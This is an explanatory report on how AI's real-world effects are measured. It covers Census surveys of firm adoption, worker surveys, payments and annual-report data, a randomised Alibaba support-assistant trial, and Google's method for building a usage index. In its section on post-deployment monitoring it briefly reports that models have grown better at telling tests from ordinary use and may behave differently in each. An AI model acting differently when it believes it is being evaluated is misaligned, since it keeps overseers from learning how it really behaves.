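# Measuring AI's Real-World Effects as They Happen: Surveys, Usage Data, Incident Records and Logs

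## What it means to measure AI's effects as they happen

Measuring AI's real-world effects means gathering evidence about which firms and workers use AI systems, what they use them for, and what then changes in hiring, pay, output, learning or injuries. This differs from the more familiar testing of AI models, in which a developer or outside evaluator sets a model fixed tasks and scores the answers. Governments want the evidence for labour and safety policy, and companies want to know where the technology is profitable. Researchers have also learned to distrust forecasts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cites a prominent study that judged roughly a quarter of US jobs vulnerable to offshoring; a decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth.

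The evidence comes from surveys of firms and households, payroll and spending data, AI companies' records of their own traffic, databases of reported harms, and logs from deployed systems. Much of it exists for other purposes, and people easily mistake what a figure measures.

### One support team, five different quantities

Capability is what a model can do in tests. Exposure is an estimate of how far AI could do or assist with an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone in that occupation uses it. Adoption is whether a firm or person uses AI at all in a stated period. Use is what adopters do with AI and how much they use it (the intensity of use). An outcome is a change in the world that use may cause.

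A customer service team shows how much these can differ. In 2023 the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba built an assistant for the staff who handle refunds, exchanges and late deliveries by chat on its shopping platform Taobao. The assistant showed the agent, but not the customer, a suggested diagnosis of the problem and a solution, which the agent could send with one click, edit or ignore. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a four-week trial in early 2024, in which Alibaba gave the assistant to 2,895 agents picked at random from a group of 5,940 with less than a year in the job.

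Capability is the easiest part to measure. A developer could use a test as the data source, running the assistant on old chats and counting the correct diagnoses.

Measures of exposure to AI start from a list of the tasks in each job. For the United States, the list is O\*NET, a government database of occupations and their tasks. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues scored such tasks by whether a language model could make them at least twice as fast: 1 if the model alone could, 0.5 if it needed extra software, and 0 otherwise. In March 2026 Anthropic combined those scores with records of how people use Claude. Its measure counts a task only if it appears often enough in work-related Claude traffic, with full weight for automation (handing the whole task to AI) and half weight for augmentation (working on it together with AI). Customer service representatives ranked second among all occupations,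 behind computer programmers. CBS News reported their figure as 70 percent and explained it as the share of tasks that AI "could potentially speed up or help perform", which leaves out that the figure is partly a measure of use. The distinction matters because, in computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, while Claude traffic covered 33 percent.

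The task list goes out of date. Release 31.0 of O\*NET updated 208 of the roughly 800 occupations that Anthropic counts in the database, and added or revised emerging tasks for only 49. A task that AI created last spring, such as checking machine-drafted replies, may well be missing from the list.

Alibaba adopted the assistant on 23 January 2024. For a similar US retailer, the adoption data would come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), in which the Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI. The retailer would answer yes whether the assistant drafted every reply or hardly any. Even the share of businesses that use AI is uncertain. The estimates for 2025 collected in Nathan Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* range from 9 to 78 percent.

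Ni and colleagues measured use from the company's session logs. Agents with access used a suggestion in 21.5 percent of their chats. Of these agents, 17.9 percent never used the tool and 6.2 percent used it every time. Agents with lower customer ratings before the trial tended to use the tool more, so simply comparing users with non-users would have made it look worse than it was.

Access to the tool cut the time agents needed to identify a customer's issue by 7.9 percent and the length of the whole chat by 1.1 percent. It raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, and it had no detectable effect on how many customers came back with the same issue within three days. These effects are averaged over every agent who had access, including those who ignored the tool. Dividing them by the increase in use that access caused gives the effect of using the tool, which is roughly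 four times as large. For customer ratings, it is 0.184 points.

*Generative AI at Work*, an earlier study of 5,172 support agents by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, found that an assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15 percent on average. That does not contradict the Alibaba result, because issues per hour and repeat contacts are different outcomes. Neither result shows whether there are now fewer support jobs. That requires employment data, such as the monthly Current Population Survey (CPS) of households, the payroll files of the company ADP, or the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI), which the Census Bureau builds from states' unemployment insurance records. The last two are administrative records, meaning data that somebody collected to run a programme or a business and that others reuse for statistics.

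### Why tests before release cannot predict effects in use

The Alibaba trial also showed a problem that no test of the assistant would have caught. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. Taobao's agents handle between two and three chats at once, and when the best of them used the assistant in a chat, they spent longer away from it and replied more slowly in its later stages. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted these agents' workflow, which fits the evidence but isn't proved by it. If they are right, the problem came from how skilled agents divided their attention and had little to do with the quality of the suggested text.

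*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) makes the general case for monitoring AI after deployment. Risks arise from real use, which depends on how systems interact with people and institutions. Connecting a model to other tools can extend its abilities in ways its testers did not foresee. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from ordinary use, and may behave differently in each.

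The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) bases its programme on this complaint. In its white paper, *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue that benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) treat the variety of human behaviour as noise. People phrase requests differently, misread answers, find workarounds or give up. Schwartz and Waters call this variety "user entropy", and the model's own randomness compounds it. A benchmark may show that a model invents facts 11 percent of the time, but a manager needs to know 11 percent of what and for whom, and whether staff catch the errors or pass them on. Schwartz and Waters compare benchmarks to clinical trials, and pilots and incident reports to a doctor's case notes. They argue that AI evaluation lacks a counterpart to epidemiology that would follow use across many sites over time.

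FRAME's approach has two parts. In a "testing sandbox", large remote panels work through realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report what they did, while scripted chatbot sessions cover the same scenarios for comparison. A "metrics hub" turns the results into indicators of use, rework, reliance and abandonment. This should reveal much that benchmarks miss. But panel members work on stand-in tasks, with no customers of their own and no job at risk, so the sandbox is somewhere between a laboratory test and a deployment. FRAME is still developing it.

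### Lag, coverage gap and denominator

Lag is the time between an event and the publication of data that shows it. The Census Bureau asked firms in the 2023 round of its Annual Business Survey (ABS) about their use of AI from 2020 to 2022, and released the answers in autumn 2024. The newly published figures therefore almost entirely described the period before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

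A coverage gap is a part of real AI use or harm that a data source cannot capture. Alibaba's assistant ran on the company's own Qwen models, so the usage data that Anthropic and OpenAI publish do not include its chats. Stein and colleagues point out that models anyone can download widen the gap, because users can run them on private machines and leave no central record.

A denominator is the amount of use, or the number of people, against which a count must be set to give a rate. Suppose a support team logs 20 complaints about wrong refund advice from its assistant in March and 40 in June. If the assistant drafted 10,000 replies in March and 40,000 in June, the rate fell from two per thousand to one per thousand while the count doubled. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, add that a raw count also moves with people's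 readiness to report. (They follow epidemiologists in calling the denominator "exposure", which has nothing to do with the exposure of an occupation.)

### The main sources

The lags given below for the federal surveys come from Goldschlag's review. Ramp, a payments company, publishes an index of which of its business customers pay for AI. A usage index is a regularly published summary of usage records, which are the data an AI provider holds about conversations, requests and agents' sessions. Incident databases collect news reports of AI incidents, in which an AI system led to harm. The main ones are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, which also covers hazards, in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm.

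| Source | Who holds it | What it records | Usual lag | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and other pre-release tests | Developers, outside evaluators | Performance on set tasks | None; often out at release | What people do with the system |
| O\*NET with exposure scores | US government; researchers | Tasks in each job that AI could speed up | Updates cover some occupations at a time | Whether anyone uses AI for them |
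| BTOS | Census Bureau | Whether a firm uses AI | Under a month | Intensity of use; only 10 to 15 percent of firms respond |
| ABS | Census Bureau | AI use and firms' own view of its effects | About two years | Years without AI questions |
| CPS | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Work and unemployment by occupation | Short; monthly survey | No AI questions; too small for narrow groups |
| QWI | Census Bureau | Hires, departures and earnings | About three quarters | Occupation and AI use |
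| Payroll files | ADP and similar companies | Employment by age and job | Short for the company; outsiders wait for access | Firms that are not clients; AI use |
| Spending data | Ramp | Paid AI subscriptions | Short | Free tools; firms that are not customers |
| Usage records and indices | AI providers | Tasks people bring to a model | None for the provider; longer for the public | Other providers' users; what happened afterwards |
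| Session logs and telemetry (automatic measurements from a running system) | The firm that deploys the system | Each use, with times and results | None inside the firm; outsiders may never get them | Every other firm |
| Incident databases | Non-profit groups, the OECD | Harms in the news | Depends on press coverage | Slow, diffuse or unreported harms; the denominator |

Sources that record AI use seldom record its results, and the employment data don't record AI use. Researchers link the two with exposure scores, which are guesses about who is affected. Alibaba's logs recorded both AI use and results for each chat, which made the trial so informative, though only about one company's newer staff.

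### Where the idea of public monitoring came from

In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, Whittlestone and Clark's *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* proposed that governments do this work systematically. It defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as continuing to measure over time so that changes become visible. Its leading example was facial recognition. A one-off academic audit in 2018 had found that commercial systems performed unevenly across gender and skin type, and the US standards agency NIST followed in 2019 with tests of more than a hundred systems. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such results to be produced continuously. They expected officials to test products that any customer could buy, and explicitly did not ask for privileged access to company information.

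That limit made sense for face recognition, because an inspector can find the fault by running the product on a set of photographs. It suits chatbots poorly, because an inspector who buys a subscription still cannot see what millions of other people ask. By 2024 Stein and colleagues were urging governments to request data from companies, including the volume of use by sector and region and the purposes behind requests. They sorted the information into three kinds, which match adoption, use and outcomes fairly closely: how models get into products and industries, how people use those products, and what impacts and incidents follow. Their main point was that governments should link the three, since an incident report means little without data on the use behind it. They acknowledged that privacy, commercial secrecy and cost were obstacles. They also noted that accident investigation, one of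 their precedents, has sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still uses these three categories, and notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and NIST's guidance on generative AI both call for monitoring after release. Mengesha and colleagues observe that the EU's rules do not say how to analyse the data. Whittlestone and Clark had also predicted that if governments held back, private interests would fund measurement to suit themselves. AI companies, including Clark's own company, Anthropic, now publish much of the most detailed usage data. The public therefore depends on figures that these companies can stop publishing at any time, though this does not prove the prediction.

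### Begin with the decision

Whittlestone and Clark warned that their own proposal could fail if a government set up a measurement body that had no direct contact with the people who make specific decisions, and so produced information those people could not use. To avoid this, they recommended starting with small pilots, each designed for a known policy need and a known official.

The first step, before choosing any source, is to write down the decision that the measurement should inform, including who will make it, by what date and between which options. The rule that ties a figure to an action can come later. The question to measure should follow from the decision. Mengesha and colleagues offer the template "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the event to count and T the period. A support team might ask, "Among refund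 chats in which an agent sent an AI suggestion, how many lead to a repeat contact within three days, per month?" Broken down by skill, the answer would help a manager decide whether to give the assistant to the most skilled agents, but a manager deciding how many people to hire needs a different question.

Alibaba's trial of the assistant ended on 19 February 2024, and the company launched it for all its agents the next day. Alibaba judges whether an issue is resolved by whether the customer comes back within three days, and that period had not yet passed for customers from the last days of the trial. Its managers therefore launched the assistant without the complete figure for repeat contacts.

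## Counting the firms and workers that use AI

Alibaba could look up in its session logs which agents had used the assistant. Nobody keeps such a log for a whole economy, so researchers estimate adoption by surveying a sample of firms or workers, or by inferring use from what firms buy and publish. Their estimates for 2025 range from 9 to 78 percent, mainly because they differed on which uses and technologies qualify, who should answer, and whether a large employer counts for more than a small one. Sampling error explains very little of the gap.

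### A questionnaire every two weeks

In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note that compares three surveys, Allen (2026) judges the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) to be the best source for the share of US businesses that use AI. Each year the Census Bureau draws about 1.2 million employers from its business register, leaving out farms, government and a few other industries. It divides them into six panels of about 200,000 and contacts one panel every two weeks, so each firm gets the form once every twelve weeks for a year. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) estimates that the form takes about nine minutes. Participation is voluntary, and in late 2025 a response rate of 10 to 15 percent produced about 20,000 answers a round.

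The Census Bureau compensates for nonresponse by giving more weight to answers from the kinds of firm that respond least. It adjusts the weights first by state and firm size, then by sector and firm size (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026). This works if, for example, the small law firms that respond use AI about as much as those that don't. If firms that like new software are also more likely to fill in an online form, the published rate is too high, and the margin of error does not reflect this bias.

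The margin of error covers only the error that comes from surveying a random sample instead of every firm. Suppose 25,000 firms answer and 18 percent say they use AI. The standard error of a share p among n respondents is √(p(1 − p)/n), so in this case it is √(0.18 × 0.82 / 25,000), or 0.24 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95 percent margin of error, about half a point either way. With the same share but only 300 respondents, as there might be for one sector in one state, the standard error is 2.2 points and the margin is about four.

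Actual errors are larger than this formula implies because some firms' answers carry much more weight than others'. The Bureau estimates its errors by leaving out a tenth of the sample at a time and measuring how much the result changes. A table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's compilation of the Census figures, shows that the national rate fell from 18.9 to 17.5 percent in two weeks in early 2026, then rose to 18.2 percent two weeks later. That fall is nearly twice the margin the formula gives for the difference between two rounds. It is unlikely that one business in seventy stopped using AI for a couple of weeks.

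Survey estimates for small groups are easy to misread. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of BTOS data and stated in its title that AI adoption was trending down at large companies. Use among firms with at least 250 employees appeared to fall from about 14 to 12 percent. Only about 2 percent of BTOS respondents, or some 440 a round, are firms of that size, so the margin of error for a single round is about three percentage points. The chart averaged six rounds, but that still leaves a margin of more than one point. Willison (2026) redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Under a broader survey question, the rate for these firms had risen from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October.

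The Bureau withholds any estimate whose standard error is more than half the estimate, and some others to protect confidentiality. Goldschlag found about 28 percent of the state-level figures missing. By the formula for a simple random sample, an estimate of 18 percent fails the standard-error test only when fewer than about 19 firms answer, while an estimate of 2 percent fails when fewer than about 200 do. Figures are therefore most likely to be missing where the answer being counted is rare, and an analyst who averages the remaining figures will tend to overstate how common it is.

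### Two changes of wording

Until autumn 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* explains that this wording was meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. A bakery that wrote its advertisements with ChatGPT could truthfully answer no. On 17 November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions" instead. The share of businesses reporting AI use rose to 17.3 percent, from what the Economic Innovation Group puts at 10 percent in September.

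Nearly all of the jump came from the new wording of the question. A government shutdown had stopped collection for the six weeks before the change, so about eight weeks separate the last round with the narrow question from the first with the broad one. Under the old question the rate had risen by 3.9 points in a year, and at that pace growth would account for about 0.6 of a point in eight weeks.

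The increase also varied by industry. Allen found that the rate rose by 10.6 points in professional services, an increase of 47 percent, and by 7.5 points in manufacturing, an increase of 159 percent. That makes sense if manufacturers use AI mostly for office work, such as drafting sales letters, which isn't part of producing their goods. A consultant who drafts a report with AI is producing the service itself. So multiplying every industry's old figures by 1.7 wouldn't make them comparable with the new ones.

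The second change came on 19 October 2026. An executive order had told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", so the Bureau now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI" and notes that this was formerly called AI. It also replaced the examples of machine learning and voice recognition with data analysis, marketing, coding and customer service agents. The unfamiliar name may make some firms less likely to say yes, while the familiar examples may remind others that they use AI, so the two changes could offset each other.

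The share of US employers that reported using AI was 24.6 percent in the last round under the old name. It was 24.2 percent in the next round and 25.0 percent in the one after, which covered the two weeks to 1 November 2026. Each panel returns after twelve weeks, so comparing a panel with its own previous round is a fairer test. The rate for the first panel to see the new name rose from 21.8 to 24.2 percent, an increase of 2.4 points. The national rate had risen by 2.3 points in the twelve weeks before that, so the new name has made no visible difference so far.

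### Firms or jobs

An economy can have three different but correct rates of AI use, depending on whether we count firms that use AI, workers employed at those firms, or workers who use AI themselves. Suppose an economy has nine shops with 10 workers each and an insurer with 210, for 300 workers in all. If the insurer and one shop use AI, the adoption rate is two firms in ten, or 20 percent. Those two firms employ 220 of the 300 workers, so the rate weighted by employment is 73 percent, though most of those 220 may never use AI. If 60 people at the insurer and 3 at the adopting shop use AI, and 12 workers in other shops use a chatbot without telling the owner, then 75 of the 300 workers are users, or 25 percent.

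US jobs are similarly concentrated in large firms. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of all firms but have 27 percent of the jobs. Those with 250 or more make up under 1 percent and have 56 percent of the jobs.

The fullest account of what these firms do with AI comes from extra questions that the Bureau added to the BTOS from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) pools about 117,000 responses from all six panels, with a response rate of around 10 percent. In this data, 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the rate was between 50 and 60 percent.

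Of the firms that had adopted AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy and business development (45 percent) or IT (41 percent). Production and distribution were among the least common. Bonney and colleagues asked separately about the tasks for which workers use generative AI. Writing or editing was the most common, at 85 percent, followed by looking up information (50 percent) and analysing documents (47 percent).

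Workers used AI in their tasks at 23 percent of firms, while 18 percent of firms had adopted it in a business function. Some workers evidently start using AI before their employer adopts it. Some firms that have adopted AI also report that workers don't use it in their tasks, perhaps because the system runs in the background.

Sixty-six percent of users rely on AI only to augment tasks, and 91 percent use it to augment at least some. Among the firms that had replaced tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a small number. Goldschlag takes lower shares from the same paper: 44 percent of AI-using firms augment workers, 10 percent replace tasks and 11 percent create new ones. The two sets agree only if the higher shares leave out users that reported no effect on tasks. They probably do, but the denominator is worth checking before quoting the 66 percent.

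The same caution applies to the most quoted result, which concerns jobs. The Bureau asked firms twice, two years apart, how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports both rounds. In the earlier round, 2.8 percent of firms said AI had increased employment and 2.6 percent said it had decreased it. In the later round, 2.3 percent reported an increase, 2.0 percent reported a decrease, and 95.7 percent reported no change.

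These percentages are probably shares of the firms that use AI. In the earlier round, 5.4 percent reported some effect when only about 5 percent of firms used AI, so if the figure were a share of all firms, practically every user would have had to change its headcount. If they are shares of AI users, the 2 percent that cut jobs in the later round come to roughly one US firm in 280.

These figures are shares of firms, so a bank that cuts 2,000 jobs counts the same as a café that cuts one. A firm that decides not to replace people who leave may also answer "no change". Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more functions, and firms that had invested more in adapting their operations to it, were more likely to report a decrease. After accounting for those two factors, they found no significant link between workers' use of AI in their own tasks and job cuts. These are correlations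 among firms' own opinions, and payroll records are a better source for the number of jobs.

### Asking executives and asking workers

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Across the four countries, 69 percent of firms used AI, and in the United States 78 percent did. The researchers counted everything from language models to robotics and autonomous vehicles as AI. Only 54 percent of US firms used language models to generate text. The US data come from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey, and both US figures are weighted by employment.

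More than two thirds of the executives used AI themselves, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. They predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and cut employment by 0.7 percent. These predictions are roughly consistent, since producing 0.8 percent more with 0.7 percent fewer workers would raise output per worker by about 1.5 percent. Employees instead expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. The survey doesn't show which group is right, though executives have more say over hiring.

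In household surveys, workers report their own AI use. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming built the Real-Time Population Survey to resemble the government's Current Population Survey, and added questions on generative AI in 2024. By November 2025, 41 percent of workers said they used it at work, up nearly ten points in a year. The share depends heavily on how often workers must use it to be counted. About 35 percent had used it at least once in the previous week, and 12 percent had used it every day. Pew and Gallup found lower shares for 2025, at 21 and 19 percent of workers. CBS News, in *How much time does AI save at work?* (2026), reported newer Census Bureau data in which about 55 percent of workers said they used AI on the job. Their most common use was searching for information, whereas firms had most often named writing.

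The firms' answers conflict with the workers' answers. Bonney and colleagues find that workers use AI in their tasks at 23 percent of firms, and that these firms employ 41 percent of the workforce. In the household survey, 41 percent of workers use AI. Both results could be right only if everyone at those firms used AI and nobody elsewhere did. Differences in coverage, such as the absence of government from the BTOS, could not explain the gap. Either workers overstate their use or the people who fill in the Census form miss much of it.

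The second explanation seems more likely, since executives also report far more AI use than the Census respondents do. Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives have the clearest view of their firms, whereas a junior employee may fill in the Census form. Allen points out, however, that 10 to 11 percent of BTOS respondents answer "do not know", which suggests that many of those who can't tell admit it. He also doubts that use hidden from employers still accounts for much, because the executives' figures are so high. But the executives aren't the people who fill in the Census form, so what they know may never reach it.

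### From 9 to 78

| Measure | What counts as use | Whose share | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, September 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | Firms | 10% |
| BTOS, November 2025 | AI in any business function | Firms | 17% |
| BTOS supplement, winter 2025–26 | AI in a business function | Firms, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Generative AI at work | Workers | 41% |
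| Ramp's index, February 2026 | A paid AI subscription | Ramp's business customers | 48% |
| Atlanta Fed executive survey, November 2025 | Language models | Firms, weighted by employment | 54% |
| The same | Any AI technology, including robots | Firms, weighted by employment | 78% |

The lowest estimate, 9 percent, is the BTOS average for 2025 under the narrow question. Asking about any business function raises it to 17 or 18 percent, and weighting by employment raises it to 32 percent. The executives' figure, which is weighted the same way, is 46 points higher. Firms that have some AI technology but no language model account for 24 of those points, though this number is rough because the Census Bureau also listed machine learning among its examples. The other 22 points probably reflect who answered and how seriously they took the question. Allen suggests that BTOS respondents, used to the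 old wording, may still report only substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to say they are using AI. He does not estimate the size of either effect.

A policymaker needs the firm count to estimate how many businesses a training subsidy might reach, and the employment-weighted figure to estimate how many people work somewhere that has AI, but neither measures how many people use it. Allen treats the executives' 78 percent as an upper bound on workplace access.

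### Slower forms, card payments and annual reports

The ABS reaches between 300,000 and 850,000 businesses, depending on the year, and its longer form has room for questions about why a firm adopted AI and what happened next. The Census Bureau included questions on AI or related technologies only in the 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023 rounds. Over those rounds, the share of firms using AI rose from about 3 percent to about 6 percent. Respondents were thinking mostly of machine vision and sales forecasts, since even the questions in the 2023 round covered almost entirely the time before ChatGPT.

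Another slow survey, the Annual Integrated Economic Survey, is due to include a question on AI spending in its 2025 wave. The Census Bureau published the 2024 results, from about 350,000 companies, on 24 November 2026, according to Newsroom America. At that pace, the first official figures on what US companies spend on AI will come out in late 2027.

Ramp already sees such payments as they happen. In its index, the share of businesses paying for AI rose from 6.6 percent at the start of 2023 to 26 percent in January 2025 and 48 percent in February 2026. By September 2026 it was more than half of Ramp's customers, which the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) wrongly describes as more than half "of all businesses". In the same month, fewer than a quarter of all employers told the Census Bureau that they used AI, paid or free. Companies that manage their expenses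 through a young financial technology firm are presumably quicker than most to buy new software. Goldschlag objects that without reweighting, the index can't show even the national trend, because Ramp's customer base may change as it grows. The index can still be a useful early signal, since a sudden jump, like the 13 points it gained over a few months in early 2025, is a reason to look closely at the next BTOS rounds.

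Annual reports are another source that needs no questionnaire. For *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) collected 9,821 reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies. They extracted every passage containing a term from a list of AI terms and used a language model to sort the passages into categories such as adoption, risk and harm. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of reports mentioning the company's own use of AI rose from 13.8 to 45.2 percent, and the share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8 to 41.2 percent.

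They checked the model's sorting against 474 passages labelled by hand. The model found 97 percent of the true adoption passages, but only 57 percent of the passages it labelled as adoption were correct, so the 45.2 percent figure is probably too high. The trend is more reliable than that figure if the model made the same mistakes at the same rate every year. One person labelled the passages, then reviewed each disagreement while seeing the model's answer, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was.

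Companies also give little detail in these reports. In 2025, only 4.3 percent of reports contained a discussion of AI risk that Jaworski and Sutton judged substantive, meaning it described a specific mechanism and gave concrete controls or targets. Only seven reports in the whole collection disclosed a harm that AI had caused. Lawyers and investors read annual reports, and a company has reasons to mention AI that have little to do with whether its staff use it, so the reports are better evidence of what boards think they should be seen discussing than of AI use.

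### Do firms do what they expect to do?

The BTOS also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. If their answers are reliable, governments can anticipate changes in adoption half a year ahead. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, Highfill and Samuels compared these expectations with what firms reported six months later, using surveys from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was at first slower than firms had expected, then briefly faster, and has lately been close to expectations.

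*Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, found that firms' predictions of AI use were within two percentage points of actual use on average. In late 2023, when about 4 percent of firms used AI, an error of two points would have equaled half of actual use. According to TechInformed's account of the paper, firms' answers in the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25 percent in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were. Accuracy varied widely between industries, and firms in finance and professional services still underestimated how much their AI use would grow.

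Highfill and Samuels think firms may be learning to judge where AI is useful to them, but they want a longer series before calling it a trend. The comparison is also between national totals, so a firm that planned to adopt AI and didn't can cancel out one that adopted it unexpectedly. The totals could match even if many individual firms were wrong. This hardly affects forecasts of the national rate, but it would matter to an official using the answers to decide which firms to help.

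In the 2019 ABS, firms that had adopted AI between 2016 and 2018 gave their reasons, and Highfill and Samuels also compared these with later production data for each industry. Industries where firms had wanted to expand their range of goods or services had relatively faster productivity growth. Industries where firms had wanted to automate labour showed no statistically significant fall in labour's contribution to output. Few firms in these industries used AI, so a real effect could easily have gone unnoticed in industry-wide data.

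### Writing the question

Survey questions about AI have to define it, and existing definitions differ widely. The ABS described AI as a branch of computer science "devoted to making machines intelligent", which is little help to respondents without a technical background. For its latest supplement, the Census Bureau defined generative AI by what it produces and named ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude. Brand names are easy to recognise, but they go out of date, and they don't help a respondent whose accounting software has built-in AI that isn't labelled as AI.

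Survey designers also need to choose the period and the threshold for use carefully. Asking about AI use "in the last two weeks" shows change more clearly than asking about "ever", but can miss a firm that uses AI once a quarter to prepare its accounts. A yes-or-no question was informative when 4 percent of firms said yes. As that share rises, differences among users matter more, and a question about hours of use or the number of tasks becomes worth adding.

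Improving a survey question can make new results hard to compare with earlier ones. The Bureau could have avoided most of this problem in November 2025 by randomly giving half of one panel the old wording and half the new. With about 10,000 answers in each half, it would have known the effect of the change to within about a percentage point.

Goldschlag wants the government to build on surveys it already runs. Each year, the Census Bureau would ask about AI in the Annual Business Survey and repeat the AI supplement to the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Current Population Survey, which covers more than 65,000 households a month, would add questions on whether people use AI at work and at home, and for which tasks. By comparison, each 2024 wave of the Real-Time Population Survey had 2,500 to 5,000 respondents. The new Current Population Survey questions would be the most valuable addition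 because they would record a person's AI use alongside their employment.

Goldschlag's most ambitious suggestion is to add questions to the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers each month how many people they hired and how many left. Employers would also say whether they use AI and, possibly, how many of those hires and departures were due to it. A bipartisan group of senators has asked for something similar. The second question would give a number of jobs, whereas the BTOS gives only a share of firms. Goldschlag expects the answers to become less reliable over time, because the longer a firm has used AI, the harder it is to separate AI's effects from those of the firm's other changes. For example, a company that reorganises a department around a new AI system and loses a large customer in the same quarter knows how many people left,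 but can only guess how many of them left because of AI.

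## Building an economic index from AI usage records

Employers can say in a survey whether they use AI, but hardly any could say what share of last month's chats were about fixing spreadsheets. The companies that run the models have a record of every chat. These records are full of names, illnesses and trade secrets, so the companies can't publish them as they are, and economists could do little with millions of unsorted conversations anyway. To make a usage index, a company sorts and counts the records and removes anything that could identify a person. Language models do most of the sorting, so their mistakes affect the figures.

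### One request, step by step

In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) explain in unusual detail their method for sorting 14,653,926 interactions with Google's AI by the jobs and household activities they belong to. For example, suppose a bookkeeper at a bakery asks the Gemini app for a spreadsheet formula that flags invoices paid twice, then copies the answer and closes the window.

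Between 6 and 19 April 2026, Google sampled about 5 million interactions from each of three products: the Gemini app, AI Mode (a chat version of Google search) and the Gemini API, through which other software calls the model. It left out very short requests, those from its own staff, and those that got no answer. Google doesn't log the text of paid API requests, so the API sample contains only free ones.

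Because the three products differ in size, Google then weights each one by its real traffic in each country. Nearly 99 percent of the API requests concerned work, compared with 13 percent of conversations in the other two products, so a plain average of the three would put work at about 42 percent of all use, regardless of how much traffic each product had.

These two weeks also included the US tax deadline. Google finds that government services and civic duties make up a share of personal AI use almost twenty times their share of Americans' time, and paying taxes, fines and fees is among the biggest items in that category. Anthropic, which now samples all year round, found tax questions eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May. Google warns that tax season may have inflated the figures for some occupations, and it probably also inflated the figure for government services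 and civic duties.

After sampling, Google runs filters that remove contact details, financial and health information, and similar data, and replaces account identifiers with random ones that nobody can match to its other logs. A Gemini model then classifies each conversation by whether it is part of someone's paid work. Job hunting and studying count as non-work. The bookkeeper's request counts as work, so Gemini summarizes the professional task in a sentence or two and lists the tools and knowledge involved. Google then deletes the full text.

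Google then clusters the summaries. A model converts each one into a long list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and an algorithm groups the closest ones. ATLAS has 550,407 clusters, with an average of about 27 interactions in each. Gemini gives every cluster a title and a summary. Google applies all later labels to whole clusters, so the bookkeeper's chat gets its cluster's label.

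Gemini matches each work cluster to one of the 18,797 tasks in O\*NET. It first chooses among 34 families of occupations, then among the occupations in that family, then among that occupation's tasks. The bookkeeper's cluster might be matched to bookkeeping clerks and a task about checking figures. Google shuffles the options every time because language models tend to pick options in certain positions in a list. Gemini matches personal conversations to the 456 activities of the American Time Use Survey in the same way.

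Finally, Gemini labels what people wanted from the AI. "Task automation" means that the AI does the core task, or a major part of it, from start to finish. The other four labels are partial drafting, review, ideation and looking things up. The bookkeeper's request counts as partial drafting because it was for one component of a larger checking job. People wanted task automation in more than a quarter of conversations about routine cognitive work, but in under 10 percent of those about non-routine cognitive work, meaning analysis or creative work that can't be reduced to fixed rules.

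Google's headline result is that AI use spans occupations that employ 88 percent of US workers. An occupation counted if at least 50 people anywhere in the world used Gemini for something on its task list during the two weeks studied, so the figure is not the share of workers who use AI. A task counted as in use if at least 25 people used Gemini for it. Among occupations with any tasks in use, the median had 21 percent of its tasks in use.

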